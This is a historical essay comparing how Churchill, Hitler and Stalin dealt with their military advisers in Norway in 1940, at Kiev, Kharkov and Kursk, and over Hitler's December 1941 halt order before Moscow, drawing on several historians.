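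The committee changed its objective several times. On the evening of 9 April Churchill advised it to aim for Narvik and leave Trondheim alone, and General Sir Edmund Ironside, the head of the army, agreed. Then the Norwegian government urgently asked for Trondheim to be recaptured, because it was the country's third-largest town and the key to its road and rail links. The French and the Foreign Office also pressed for action there. On the morning of 13 April the Chiefs of Staff still insisted on keeping the Narvik force together, except for the French contingent, which they thought could go elsewhere.

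That afternoon the battleship *Warspite* and her destroyers finished off the German destroyers at Narvik, and leaders in London began to treat the town as all but captured. That night the committee authorised sending the British 146th Brigade to Namsos, a small port north of Trondheim. The order reached the convoy on the evening of the 14th, when the ships were about 130 miles from their original destination.

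This was the closest Churchill came to overriding military advice in Norway. His committee went against advice the Chiefs of Staff had given a few hours earlier. But the navy had been lobbying for the diversion since the 11th, the War Cabinet had already asked for operations around Trondheim, and the Chiefs reconsidered the move on the 14th before the order went out. All of them expected Narvik to fall more easily than it did.

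The committee also planned a direct naval attack on Trondheim, called Operation Hammer. Forbes replied on 14 April that it was not feasible unless the government would accept very heavy losses to German bombers. The Admiralty answered, "Pray consider this important project further". The next day Forbes said London had misunderstood him, and that he expected no great difficulty on the naval side if the troops travelled in warships. He still considered it a gamble. The Admiralty's reply put pressure on him, much as Churchill's telegram had put pressure on Carden in 1915, but Forbes got the change he wanted.

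The date for Hammer, the planned attack, kept slipping, from 22 April to 26 April at the earliest. The general chosen to lead the troops had a stroke, and his successor was in an air accident two days later. On 18 April the cruiser *Suffolk* returned from almost seven hours of air attack with the sea washing over her quarterdeck. By the next morning the Chiefs of Staff had turned against Hammer, chiefly because it would put almost the whole Home Fleet within reach of German bombers. Chamberlain could accept their advice or replace at least one of them. Churchill backed the Chiefs of Staff, and the committee dropped the attack.

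So Churchill deferred on the decision where his critics might most have expected him to override military advice. The decision may also have been wrong. Derry found that the Germans had only two battalions to hold the town, its airfield and the mouth of the fjord, and he concludes that a prompt attack could probably have retaken the port. He also concludes that the Allies could not have held it for long, because they lacked the necessary fighters and anti-aircraft guns.

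The Allies now tried to close in on Trondheim by land, from Namsos in the north and Aandalsnes in the south. Churchill described this as moving "from a more hazardous to a less hazardous operation". German aircraft wrecked the base at Namsos on 20 April, and within three days German troops had beaten both British brigades. The Chiefs of Staff revived the plan for a naval attack, and Chamberlain gave preliminary orders for it on the 25th. The next morning the committee abandoned it and decided to withdraw from central Norway.

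Stratagem's *Strategic Muddle* traces these swings to a belief, shared by ministers and their military advisers, that strategy meant turning a policy into plans step by step. They neglected to compare what they wanted with the forces they had. Arguing harder with the Chiefs of Staff would have helped only if someone had asked whether those forces could achieve those aims.

### Lord Cork and General Mackesy

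The two commanders of the expedition to Narvik had different instructions. Admiral of the Fleet Lord Cork had only spoken ones, from Pound, the committee and Churchill, who briefed him in a car on the way to the House of Commons. Cork understood that he was to take the town as fast as possible. Major-General Pierse Mackesy had written orders from the War Office not to land against serious opposition until he had enough troops, and a note in which Ironside told him that "boldness is required". When the two met on 15 April, they found that they had left Britain with "diametrically opposite views" of the task (Derry).

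Cork wanted to attack at once, but Mackesy refused. He had no artillery, almost no mortar ammunition and no landing craft, because London had not equipped his force for an opposed landing. His men would have had to face machine guns in open boats and then advance through several feet of snow. He warned that the attempt would turn "the snows of Narvik" into another Passchendaele, and many senior naval and army officers on the spot agreed.

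The government told Mackesy that waiting would bring him no more troops, and that it would take responsibility for any losses. When he still would not move, it put Cork in command of the whole expedition. Cork then tried the snow himself and found that he easily sank to his waist. On 24 April his ships bombarded Narvik for three hours, but the Germans showed no sign of surrendering, and he sent no troops ashore.

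Churchill kept pressing Cork, telling him that "every day that Narvik remains untaken, even at severe cost, imperils the whole enterprise." In early May Cork ordered an assault, met a series of military objections, and referred them to London. The Chiefs of Staff would not advise on tactics, but said they would welcome vigorous action and would support him in taking risks (Derry). On 20 May the Cabinet discussed ordering the assault directly and put it off.

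Churchill pressed for speed and helped to put a more aggressive man in charge, but neither he nor the Cabinet ever gave the order that would have taken the decision from the commanders. He had added to the confusion earlier, in the informal briefing. A joint headquarters would probably have noticed that the admiral's instructions did not match the general's. Derry leaves open whether Cork's attack would have worked. The Germans were scattered and short of supplies, and Hitler was thinking of giving up Narvik that week, though Mackesy could not have known that.

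### Air power and surprise

The German air force probably contributed more to the Allied defeat in Norway than the quarrels in London did. Germany assigned 1,212 aircraft to the invasion of Norway and Denmark, and its troops seized every usable airfield in the south. The one British fighter squadron sent to central Norway had to fly from a frozen lake, and German bombers practically destroyed the squadron within a day. Without an airfield, the Allies could not bring in enough aircraft to capture one. Air power also kept the Royal Navy's larger ships away from the sea route to Oslo, which carried most of the German reinforcements. British submarines and mines stopped less than two per cent of them.

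Surprise decided who held the ports on the first day, and better use of intelligence could have reduced that surprise. The Admiralty had the Copenhagen report but misread it. Derry thinks, however, that foresight would not have saved the Allies from German air superiority, and that they could not have held Norway in the long run. If he is right, better decisions in London might have won Trondheim for some weeks or Narvik a month sooner, and could have kept many soldiers from being sent out to no purpose.

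On land the British lost 1,869 men and the French and Poles about 530. Norwegian casualties came to 1,335, not counting prisoners. The official German figure is 5,296, which includes men lost at sea on the way to Norway. Derry believes the two sides' losses were not very different once naval and air casualties are added.

In the naval fighting, Germany lost more ships than it could spare. The British lost the aircraft carrier *Glorious*, two cruisers and seven destroyers. Germany lost three cruisers and ten destroyers, and torpedoes damaged both of its battle cruisers, the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau*. By the end of June, Germany had one heavy cruiser, two light cruisers and four destroyers fit for service. The German navy could therefore do little to hinder the evacuation from Dunkirk, and Churchill argued that it was not a factor when Hitler considered invading Britain that summer.

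### The Norway debate

The Commons debated the campaign on 7 and 8 May. Chamberlain blamed the lack of fighters and the speed of German reinforcement, according to a press report in Papers Past. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, said the government had lacked "a settled plan for the vital objective". The next day a Labour speaker called ministers "open to considerable censure for their conduct of affairs" (Hansard), and the party forced a vote.

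Churchill closed the debate for the government and took full responsibility for what the Admiralty had done. Lloyd George told him not to let himself become an air-raid shelter for his colleagues. The government won by 281 votes to 200, but its majority of 81 was well below the usual 200 or more because dozens of its own supporters had voted against it or abstained. Chamberlain tried to form a coalition, but Labour refused to serve under him. Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary and the other likely successor to Chamberlain, thought he could not lead the country from the House of Lords. Chamberlain resigned on 10 May, the day Germany invaded the Low Countries, and Churchill replaced him.

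The Norway campaign led to Churchill's promotion to prime minister, even though he was the minister most involved in it. Members of Parliament were voting on Chamberlain's whole conduct of the war, and Churchill had spent years warning about Germany. His experience also set him apart. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, John Kiszely, a retired British general, argues in *Anatomy of a Campaign* (2017) that most of the senior ministers other than Churchill knew little about war.

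Chamberlain had already begun to fix the system. From 1 May he let Churchill, as chairman of the committee, summon the Chiefs of Staff and direct them to prepare plans. He also gave Churchill a small staff under Major-General Hastings Ismay, who joined the Chiefs of Staff Committee. As prime minister, Chamberlain could still take the chair from him.

When Churchill became prime minister, he also made himself Minister of Defence and replaced the Military Co-ordination Committee with a Defence Committee. He now dealt directly with the Chiefs of Staff and answered for the result, so it was clear who was responsible for military policy. But there was no longer anyone above him who could settle a dispute between him and the Chiefs, so much depended on how he treated their advice.

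On 20 May, while he was still telling Cork to hurry, Churchill argued in the Defence Committee for leaving Narvik once the Allies had taken it. The Chiefs of Staff recommended the same three days later, because Britain might soon need every destroyer against an invasion. Allied troops captured the town on 28 May. On 2 June Churchill suggested keeping a garrison there for some weeks, but the evacuation went ahead, and the last troops left on 8 June.

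## Kiev in 1941 and Stalin's later reliance on his generals

In the summer of 1941 Hitler and Stalin both overruled their generals about Kiev. Hitler's commanders wanted to attack Moscow, but he sent their strongest tank force south into Ukraine. Stalin's commanders warned him that the Germans could surround the Soviet armies near Kiev, but he forbade those armies to retreat. By late September the Germans had destroyed most of them.

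Germany had invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June with three army groups, one each heading for Leningrad, Moscow and Ukraine. By August Army Group Center was two-thirds of the way to Moscow and well ahead of the other two. To its south, the Soviet Southwestern Front (a "front" was roughly equivalent to an army group) still held Kiev and the line of the Dnieper river.

### Hitler turns south

The invasion plan had left open where the army should make its main effort after the first victories. In a series of directives in July, Hitler put Leningrad and the Ukraine ahead of Moscow and ordered Army Group Center to send much of its armour to the neighbouring army groups (Ziemke and Bauer, *Moscow to Stalingrad*, 1987).

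Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief, and General Franz Halder, the chief of its general staff, objected. They expected the Soviets to commit every available soldier to defending Moscow, so an attack there would let the Germans destroy the bulk of the Red Army. According to the US Army's *German Campaign in Russia*, the German army admitted that it could argue only on military grounds, because it could not evaluate the political and economic reasons behind the directives.

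Hitler wanted to fight in the south first to capture the industry of the Donets Basin, cut off Soviet oil from the Caucasus, and stop Soviet bombers from using the Crimea to attack the Romanian oilfields that supplied Germany. He called Moscow "only a geographical term". He also thought the army's huge encirclements had let too many Soviet troops escape, and preferred smaller, tighter ones. His weather experts told him that the autumn rains came to the south in mid-September and to Moscow a month later, which also favored starting in the south. Stahel, in *Kiev 1941*, judges that Hitler's interest was "firstly economic and secondly military".

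Hitler was not sure of himself, though, and in early August he went to ask his field commanders. Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, who led Army Group Center, told him that a properly supported attack on Moscow could decide the war. Two days later Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt also recommended attacking Moscow, even though he commanded Army Group South and would have received the extra tanks. On 10 August General Alfred Jodl, the head of Hitler's operations staff, sent him a memorandum in favour of attacking Moscow. For a few days Hitler seemed to be changing his mind, and on 12 August he authorised an offensive against the capital, to begin only after Leningrad had fallen.

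On 18 August, Halder made the army's full case in a memorandum, arguing that the good weather was running out, that the worn-out tanks could cover only limited distances, and that Army Group Center could not win a decisive victory that year unless it kept its forces together. Hitler rejected the memorandum, and on 21 August he ordered the attack into the Ukraine. General Heinz Guderian, whose Second Panzer Group was to lead it, went to see Hitler on 23 August and failed to change his mind. According to Jeff Chrisman, Halder suggested to Brauchitsch that they both resign, but Brauchitsch wavered and they stayed.

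Hitler was clearly overriding his commanders, nearly all of whom opposed him, but it is less clear that he was overreaching. On 7 August Halder had asked Jodl whether Hitler mainly wanted to defeat the Soviet Union or to acquire the resources of the Ukraine and the Caucasus. Jodl thought he wanted both at once. Choosing between those aims is a strategic decision, which even Huntington's rule leaves to the political leader. Whether the army could reach Moscow before winter was a military question, which the generals should have been better able to judge than he was.

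### Stalin refuses to leave Kiev

By his own account, General Georgy Zhukov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, told Stalin on 29 July that the Germans were too weakened to go on to Moscow at once and would probably strike south first. He wanted to move troops from the Moscow sector to meet them, pull the Southwestern Front back behind the Dnieper and give up Kiev. Stalin was sure that Moscow was Hitler's main target and refused to surrender Kiev.

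Zhukov lost his post that day. Ziemke and Bauer write that Stalin removed him, while World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Kiev in 1941* says he resigned on 30 July. By Zhukov's own account, he asked Stalin to relieve him and Stalin did. Marshal Boris Shaposhnikov replaced him, and Zhukov went to command the Reserve Front west of Moscow.

Stalin recognised the danger. On 19 August, two days before Hitler gave his order, Shaposhnikov told Zhukov that he and Stalin now agreed with the forecast of an attack to the south. The Stavka, the supreme headquarters through which Stalin directed the war, passed the warning to the commanders in the Ukraine and, in the same message, repeated their orders to hold Kiev. Stalin was relying on a new army group under General Andrei Yeremenko to stop Guderian, and gave it reserves from other sectors, but Yeremenko's attacks failed.

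Guderian's tanks started south on 25 August. By 10 September they were past Konotop, far north-east of Kiev, and General Ewald von Kleist's tanks then struck north from a bridgehead on the Dnieper to meet them. On 11 September Marshal Semyon Budyonny, who commanded the south-western theatre, asked permission to withdraw. Stalin refused and replaced him with Marshal Semyon Timoshenko.

Timoshenko soon reached the same conclusion as Budyonny. On 16 September, the day the two German forces met about 120 miles east of Kiev, he sent General Mikhail Kirponos, the commander of the Southwestern Front, a spoken order to retreat. Kirponos refused to move without Stalin's explicit permission, a decision Weapons and Warfare calls "politically prudent". He had good reason to be careful, because in July Stalin had executed General Dmitry Pavlov, the commander of the Western Front, for his defeat in the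 first days of the war. Moscow's permission came late on the 17th. Kirponos died a few days later while trying to break out.

The refusals in August probably did more damage than the one on 11 September, because a retreat in early August would have been much easier. Ziemke and Bauer point out that once Kleist had crossed the Dnieper, most of the Soviet troops had farther to go to escape than the Germans had to go to trap them. If Stalin had agreed to Budyonny's request, he might have saved many of these men, but they would have been marching across open country with German tanks on both sides.

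The Germans counted 665,000 prisoners from the encirclement battle. The encyclopedia article *Battle of Kiev (1941)* gives the Soviet figure as 700,544 casualties, including 616,304 killed, captured or missing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Soviet one also includes the dead and about 84,000 wounded and sick, and it covers the whole defence of the Kiev region from early July.

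The German and Soviet figures are also hard to reconcile, because the Germans claimed more prisoners than the total the Soviets admitted losing as prisoners, missing and dead. A Soviet history cited by Ziemke and Bauer gives the Southwestern Front 677,085 men at the start of the battle and 150,541 at the end, which leaves about 527,000 to account for. The Germans probably also counted men from neighbouring fronts, reinforcements who arrived during the battle, and perhaps some labourers and civilians.

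### Did the turn south cost Germany Moscow?

Some historians, including R. H. S. Stolfi, think Hitler gave up his chance to win the war when he turned south. Stolfi argues, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Hitler's Panzers East*, that by mid-August the Germans had beaten eight of nine Soviet field armies and could have taken Moscow and won. A Soviet general captured in 1942 told the Germans that his high command had seen the delay in attacking Moscow as a second "miracle of the Marne", a reference to the battle that saved Paris in 1914, but prisoners often tell their captors what they want to hear.

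The army's timetable weakens this argument. Halder expected to be ready at the beginning of September and thought the operation would take at least two months. Even if everything had gone to plan, the Germans would have been fighting around Moscow in late October, after the rains had started. The actual offensive, Operation Typhoon, began on 2 October, so the turn south delayed the attack by about a month. Losing a month of dry roads mattered a great deal, but it is not obvious that the extra month would have been enough.

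The vehicles were also wearing out. On 4 September only 47 per cent of the German tanks in the east were fit for use. The army expected its patched-up trucks to break down for good after another 200 to 250 miles, roughly the distance from Smolensk to Moscow. The drive into the Ukraine had caused some of this wear, but the US Army study shows that the shortage of tank engines was already serious in early August, when Hitler offered 400 new engines for two panzer groups and Guderian replied that his group alone needed 300.

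The Germans would also have left Soviet armies behind them. Kunikov's Reviews (2012), a blog about books on the Eastern Front, notes that the Germans would still have had to deal with more than half a million men on the southern wing. Hundreds of thousands of other Soviet soldiers, who in reality wore themselves out attacking entrenched Germans near Smolensk, could have attacked Germans on the move. The historian David Glantz has made the same argument. The delay did give the Soviets time to rebuild their defences in front of Moscow, where they had at least 1,250,000 men by the end of September.

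Stahel thinks both sides of this debate are wrong to assume that taking Moscow or Kiev could have ended Soviet resistance, because the invasion was "a spent exercise" by late August. He told the Cambridge Blog that Guderian's panzer group finished the battle of Kiev at about a quarter of its pre-invasion strength. He attributes the scale of the victory mostly to Stalin rather than to a masterstroke by Hitler, and thinks no German planner could have counted on Stalin to keep his armies in the trap.

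Evan Mawdsley, a historian of the Soviet war effort, objected to an earlier version of this thesis, pointing out that the Germans won two or three more overwhelming victories after the summer in which Stahel says they lost. Edele (2015), who describes the exchange in a review, treats *Kiev 1941* as Stahel's reply. Edele recommends the book but complains that Stahel follows historians who stress Soviet loyalty in one chapter and cites widespread desertion in another. He also says Stahel never explains why the Red Army kept fighting so hard. This gap matters because Stahel's argument depends on that resistance.

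Mawdsley's point shows that the German army could still win huge battles in the autumn, but not that Germany could have won the war, and on that question Stahel has the better case. The generals whom Hitler overruled had also been badly wrong about the Soviet Union. On 3 July Halder wrote that Germany had won the campaign in less than fourteen days. By 11 August he was noting in his diary that the army had expected 200 Soviet divisions and had already identified 360. The historian Geoffrey Megargee writes that supplies and men were barely sufficient even for the short campaign the generals had confidently forecast. Hitler's override was therefore probably no worse than the advice he rejected. It may have lost Germany a chance of entering Moscow before winter, but it also removed a very large army from the flank of the later attack.

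Stahel argues that the battle convinced Hitler that he understood strategy much better than his generals did, and pushed Stalin to rely more on his. Stalin took longer to change than this suggests, since in May 1942 he lost another 240,000 men as prisoners in much the same way.

### Kharkov, May 1942

In March 1942 Timoshenko came to Moscow with Nikita Khrushchev, the political member of his command, and General Ivan Bagramyan, his chief of staff, to propose a large offensive in the Ukraine. Shaposhnikov persuaded Stalin that the Red Army lacked the reserves for it, and over several nights of meetings they reduced the plan to an attack on the city of Kharkov. The main thrust was to start from a bulge in the front line, with Germans on three sides. Shaposhnikov warned that this was risky. According to Aleksandr Vasilevsky, then Shaposhnikov's deputy, Timoshenko convinced Stalin that the attack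 would be a complete success.

The attack began on 12 May and at first went well. On the 17th Kleist's tanks broke into the southern side of the bulge, behind the attacking troops. Vasilevsky, who was standing in for Shaposhnikov, proposed calling off the offensive and turning the troops round. Stalin asked Timoshenko, who said he could continue the attack and stop the Germans as well, and Stalin let him go on. Timoshenko gave the order to stop on the evening of the 19th. The Germans cut off the bulge three days later.

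Participants disagreed for decades about who was to blame. In 1956 Khrushchev told the Communist Party congress that he had telephoned to ask for a halt, but that Stalin would not come to the phone and had someone else tell him to "let everything remain as it is". Bagramyan's memoirs partly support him. Zhukov, who said he was in the room while Stalin was on the telephone, denied that Timoshenko's headquarters had sent any alarming reports. Khrushchev made his claim while attacking Stalin's reputation, and after he fell from power, Soviet historians used the battle to discredit him.

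Shaposhnikov objected to the plan for the battle and got it reduced. Stalin then sided with the commander in the field over his staff in Moscow, as leaders often do, and chose the general who told him what he wanted to hear. At Kiev, by contrast, he had rejected the advice of both Zhukov in Moscow and Budyonny in the field. *Prelude to Fall Blau*, an article on the battle, is therefore too simple when it puts the responsibility on Stalin and holds that the Stavka gave in because its members feared the Gulag, the Soviet prison system.

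### Zhukov, Vasilevsky and the Stavka

Stalin took over the Stavka in July 1941, and after he became supreme commander that August its full membership seldom met. He used the members as personal advisers rather than as a committee, and had the General Staff draw up plans and send out orders. The General Staff reported to Stalin three times a day, according to Sergei Shtemenko, who later headed its operations department. Stalin also sent senior officers to the fronts as Stavka representatives, to coordinate several commanders and report back. He could therefore compare what a front commander told him with what his own representative had seen.

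From the summer of 1942, Stalin relied most on two men, Vasilevsky and Zhukov. Vasilevsky became chief of the General Staff in June. At the end of August, with the Germans at Stalingrad, Stalin made Zhukov deputy supreme commander, a year after dismissing him for advice that turned out to be right. Weapons and Warfare describes Stalin and Zhukov as similar men, single-minded and as ruthless as they needed to be, which may be why they could work together.

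Zhukov's memoirs give a famous account of how the Stalingrad counter-offensive began. On 12 September, he wrote, he and Vasilevsky were talking quietly in Stalin's office about the need for some other solution. Stalin looked up and asked, "What other solution?" They came back the next evening with an outline plan. The defenders would hold the city with as few troops as possible while the Stavka secretly assembled new armies to attack the enemy's weak flanks. Vasilevsky told much the same story.

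It may not have happened that way, since the log of visitors to Stalin's office has no entry for Zhukov between 31 August and 26 September. Yeremenko, who commanded at Stalingrad, also claimed a share in the idea. But Stalin certainly let his staff take about two months to prepare, whereas in 1941 he had usually demanded attacks at once. The offensive began on 19 November and surrounded the German Sixth Army within five days. Zhukov spent much of that month preparing another offensive at Rzhev, west of Moscow, which failed with very heavy losses. Soviet historians wrote little about it for decades.

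Much of what historians know about Stalin's dealings with his generals comes from these memoirs. Even *Triumph and Tragedy* (Volkogonov, 1989), a highly critical biography of Stalin, opens with a scene drawn from Zhukov's own recollections, in which he repeatedly asks Stalin over the telephone whether he has understood him. Both marshals wrote under Soviet censorship, and they had an obvious interest in showing that they had been right and that Stalin had learned to listen. Zhukov also claimed to have opposed the overambitious general offensive of January 1942, but archival documents suggest that he supported it. A critical essay for ISSF, a forum for historians of international security, notes that Zhukov thanked Stalin for never saying a bad word about him during the purges of the 1930s, though he always insisted that they first met in 1940. Ziemke and Bauer relied mainly on German records,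 partly because politics had coloured the Soviet accounts.

### The decision at Kursk

The evidence for 1943 is better, because Zhukov put his advice in writing before anyone knew the result. That spring the Soviets held a large bulge in the front line around Kursk, and both sides could see that the Germans would probably try to cut it off. On 8 April Zhukov wrote to Stalin that attacking first would be a mistake. He wanted Soviet forces to wear the Germans down from prepared defences, destroy their tanks, and then attack with fresh reserves.

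On 12 April Zhukov, Vasilevsky and General Aleksei Antonov of the General Staff met Stalin in Moscow, and he provisionally agreed to wait for the Germans to attack. This went against his instincts; a year earlier he had accepted a defensive strategy in principle and then ordered the attack on Kharkov anyway. During May and June 1943, as the Germans kept postponing their attack, he grew nervous about whether his troops could hold. General Nikolai Vatutin, who commanded the southern half of the bulge, urged him to attack first. Zhukov and Vasilevsky argued for waiting, and this time Stalin kept to the defensive plan. The Germans attacked on 5 July, failed to break through, and within weeks were retreating along much of the front.

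Kursk is the clearest case of Stalin taking advice he disliked. His conduct was closer to Cohen's unequal dialogue than to deference, because he questioned the plan for three months, heard a rival proposal from one of his best commanders, and could have changed his mind at any time before the attack. Stalin also gave officers more authority in general. In October 1942 he abolished the system under which political commissars shared command with them.

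Stalin is awkward to compare with Cohen's leaders because his officers feared him. In July 1942, a month after Vasilevsky became chief of the General Staff, Stalin issued Order No. 227, which forbade retreat without permission and set up units behind the lines to stop soldiers who fled. Zhukov, and at times Vasilevsky, could contradict him in private, but few officers below them would have risked it. Stalin had not shot Zhukov or Budyonny for recommending retreat in 1941, and he gave both new commands within weeks, but neither could have known beforehand that he would be spared. In 1946, once he no longer needed Zhukov to win the war, Stalin removed him as commander of the ground forces and sent him to run the Odessa military district.

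## Hitler's halt order before Moscow, 1941–42

The attack on Moscow that Hitler had postponed in August failed in the first days of December 1941. The Red Army counter-attacked at once, and the commanders of Army Group Center asked to retreat. Hitler forbade it in his halt order of 18 December. He overrode nearly all the responsible commanders, as he had when he decided to turn south in August, but this time some officers who served under him said after the war that he had been right.

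The Germans had expected most of their troops to be home by Christmas. Instead, the men were fighting in temperatures that fell well below −20°C. Most of their winter clothing was still in rear depots because the few trains getting through had to carry ammunition, fuel and food.

### From 6 to 20 December

On the afternoon of 6 December Halder told Hitler that the army in the east was down 25 per cent in strength. Hitler answered that numbers meant nothing, since the Russians had lost at least ten times as many men, and that Army Group Center should give up nothing voluntarily. Ziemke and Bauer think he was avoiding a decision. The next day he let the two panzer groups north-west of Moscow straighten their lines, but said nothing about the rest of the army group. On 8 December he issued a directive that ended the offensive, which had already stopped, and forbade withdrawals except to prepared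 positions, of which hardly any existed.

On the 9th Bock, who commanded the army group, told Halder that he could not hold off a determined attack anywhere on his front. He had his armies plan a retreat of sixty to ninety miles, to a line running from Rzhev in the north through Gzhatsk and Orel to Kursk. He had little faith in the plan, because the line would take weeks to prepare and setting out before then would be "an excursion into nowhere". Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander of the Fourth Army, pointed out that the Russians could attack the new line within three days.

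On the 10th Soviet troops cut the only road west out of Klin, the Third Panzer Group's escape route. The group recorded soldiers walking to the rear without weapons, leading a calf on a rope or pulling a sled of potatoes. Hitler was in Berlin, where he declared war on the United States on the 11th. A day later, Halder called the situation the worst crisis of the two world wars.

Brauchitsch, the army's commander-in-chief, reached Bock's headquarters on the 13th. He had a bad heart and had already decided to resign. By now Bock and his army commanders agreed that they had to fall back to the Rzhev–Kursk line. Kluge, who had changed his mind, said they must sacrifice the equipment to save the men. Brauchitsch consented on the 14th, and Hitler's adjutant, Rudolf Schmundt, telephoned for a decision. Hitler allowed short withdrawals near Kalinin, Klin and Tula, but nothing more until someone had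 done "something" to prepare a line in the rear. Bock and Brauchitsch assumed that a little work on the line would satisfy him, so Bock told the armies to get ready to withdraw.

On the 15th the army high command told Bock to expect an order from Hitler allowing his northern armies to go back thirty to forty miles and the whole army group to withdraw "gradually" to the Rzhev–Kursk line. Hitler changed his mind overnight. On the 16th he said the northern armies could complete their withdrawals if they had no other choice, but the others must close the gaps in their lines and stand fast.

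Bock told Schmundt that day that he could not say whether holding or retreating was more dangerous, because either would probably destroy the army group. At midnight Hitler telephoned Bock and said the only correct decision was "not to go a step back, to close the gaps and hold". Bock warned him that the front could rip open at any hour. Hitler replied that he would have to take that chance, and hung up.

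The written order reached the army group on the 18th. It banned larger withdrawals because the army would lose all its heavy weapons, and it required officers to personally compel their men to put up "fanatical resistance", even if the enemy had broken through on their flanks or behind them. Units could consider withdrawing only once reserves had occupied positions in the rear.

Hitler had meanwhile asked Bock to apply for sick leave, and on the 19th Kluge took over the army group. The same day Hitler accepted Brauchitsch's resignation and made himself commander-in-chief of the army. *Standing Fast*, a US Army study of German defensive methods (Wray, 1986), reports that Hitler told Halder that "this little affair of operational command is something that anybody can do". He said the real job was to train the army in National Socialism, and that he knew no general who could do it as he wanted.

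The army did not lose a strong advocate in Brauchitsch, who had lately been, in Halder's phrase, little more than a letter carrier. Halder now saw Hitler every day, and some generals found it a relief to deal with Hitler directly. But no soldier now had the authority to settle an operational question without him. On the 20th, Hitler told Halder how to blast rifle pits out of the frozen ground and said that bakers could defend their own positions.

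### The case for retreating and the case for holding

The generals wanted to save the army's trained men. A shorter line further back would give some of them rest and shelter, and free divisions to use as reserves. If the army group stayed where it was, with no reserves and gaps on both flanks, Soviet forces could surround it. Wray adds that German officers had learned to weigh risks and conserve forces, so they preferred the possible dangers of a winter retreat to the certain losses of holding their positions.

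Hitler had a serious argument that retreating would mean losing equipment. Guns had frozen into their emplacements and engines would not start, and by 7 December the Third Panzer Group had abandoned fifteen tanks and dozens of trucks, more than it would ordinarily lose in a week of heavy fighting. He also said that there was no prepared line to retreat to, and that soldiers fight less hard for a position when they know there is another one behind it. Wray considers these points at least partly correct, though he blames the lack of a prepared line on Hitler, who in November had put off the decision to build one.

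The rest of Hitler's case was fantasy. He claimed that the Russians were close to collapse after losing eight to ten million men, nearly double the real number, and that they had almost no artillery left.

A retreat could also have turned into a rout. Wray describes German units that panicked at the sight of Soviet tanks, and rearguards that the pursuing Russians overran. German officers were talking about Napoleon's retreat from Moscow in 1812. They were right to worry, but a slow withdrawal in stages was less likely to become a rout than a hasty retreat, and most of the later requests were for slow withdrawals. Kluge drew this distinction on 20 December, when he complained that Guderian was planning a "full-blown retreat".

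### Village strongpoints

Most German units could not have held a continuous line whatever Hitler ordered. In the Fourth Army, divisions had fronts of 30 to 60 kilometres, and most of their infantry companies were down to 25 to 40 men. The troops gathered in villages and defended each one from all sides, keeping a small reserve to counter-attack any Russians who got in.

Wray calls this a "tactic of weakness", though some German officers later presented it as a shrewd way to control the roads. Troops began doing it during the retreats of early December, before the halt order. They kept doing it because Hitler forbade them to withdraw, they were too few to man a line, and men who slept in the open froze. When Hitler approved the method on 26 December, much of the front was already using it.

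Defending from separate villages worked surprisingly well. The 10th Motorised Division, reduced to about the strength of an infantry regiment, held some fifty kilometres this way against seven Soviet divisions. But a single tank could destroy a wooden village from a distance, and Soviet troops could pass between the villages at night and cut the roads behind them.

Russian civilians bore much of the burden of this defence. German soldiers took civilians' felt boots and furs, and burned villages as they retreated to deny the Red Army shelter. According to *Retreat from Moscow* (Air Mail, 2019), Tim Bouverie's review of David Stahel's book on the campaign, some soldiers were uneasy about leaving thousands of people to freeze or starve, while others enjoyed it.

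### How commanders evaded the order

German officers had long practised *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command, in which a superior says what he wants done and leaves the subordinate wide discretion over how to do it. This resembles Huntington's division of labour between politicians and soldiers, applied within the army. Sonnenberger writes in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* that an officer could justify departing from his orders by a fundamental change in the situation or by a higher responsibility to his unit.

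An officer in December 1941 could easily have pleaded either. But the halt order left him little room to do so, because it required him to hold his position even after a change as fundamental as the enemy getting behind him.

Kluge softened the order when he passed it on. He told Guderian that troops should not give up ground unnecessarily, but should not hold it if they would be wiped out. Stahel (2024), in *Hitler's 'Halt Order'*, treats this as a clear departure from Hitler's text. But Kluge did not resist consistently. He begged Hitler for withdrawals almost daily and also reported the generals who withdrew without permission.

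Guderian, who led the Second Panzer Army south of Moscow, told the army group that he would file the order and not pass it on, even under threat of court-martial. On 20 December he flew to see Hitler. While he was there, Kluge telephoned to report that Guderian had already moved a regiment from each of his divisions forty miles back to the Oka river. Hitler told Guderian to hold his front where it stood, but by Christmas night his army had retreated almost to the Oka. Guderian said he was leading it in a way he could justify to his conscience. "He is a fantastic commander. But he does not obey," Kluge complained to Halder, adding that he basically agreed with Guderian (Ziemke and Bauer take both remarks from the records of the time). Hitler dismissed Guderian on the morning of 26 December.

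Guderian's successor, General Rudolf Schmidt of the Second Army, had also disobeyed. On 24 December Schmidt announced that he was giving up the towns of Novosil and Livny and could not wait for approval. Two days later he took over Guderian's command as well as his own.

By 8 January 1942 Soviet troops had cut the last cleared road behind one of the corps in General Erich Hoepner's Fourth Panzer Army, formerly a panzer group. At noon Kluge told Hoepner to alert the corps, because Hitler's permission to withdraw could come at any minute. Hoepner waited an hour and three-quarters, tried several times to reach Halder, and then ordered the withdrawal himself. That evening Kluge pointed out that he had said "prepare", not "order". Hitler dismissed Hoepner before midnight.

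Four days later Hitler let the Fourth Panzer Army go back about ten miles, which only allowed it to finish the withdrawal Hoepner had begun. In the meantime the troops had been fighting in the open, forbidden to retreat and unable to advance, and the Russians had worked out what the Germans were trying to do.

Hitler removed more than thirty generals and other senior officers that winter, by Wray's count, including some who had asked to be relieved. On 2 January, General Eccard von Gablenz, a corps commander near Rzhev, said he could not put a policeman behind every soldier. He then said he could no longer carry the responsibility.

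### The withdrawal of January 1942

Soviet forces were now trying to surround most of Army Group Center by driving from the north and south on Vyazma, a rail junction far behind its front. General Adolf Strauss, whose Ninth Army held Rzhev, begged to withdraw to the line Bock had proposed in December, which the army now called the Königsberg position. Hitler had banned the name on 2 January as a "dangerous myth".

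Kluge flew to see Hitler on the 11th and found him eager to discuss snowshoe battalions and the coming summer campaign. Two days later the army high command gave Hitler a choice. The army group could assemble about a division and a half to counter-attack at Rzhev if it stood fast, or three if it retreated to the Königsberg position. Halder noted on the 14th that Hitler knew a retreat was necessary but could not bring himself to order one.

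Hitler agreed the next day. He wrote in the confirming order that it was his first order for a major withdrawal in the war. "A sigh of relief swept the whole front," according to the Third Panzer Army's war diary, which Ziemke and Bauer quote.

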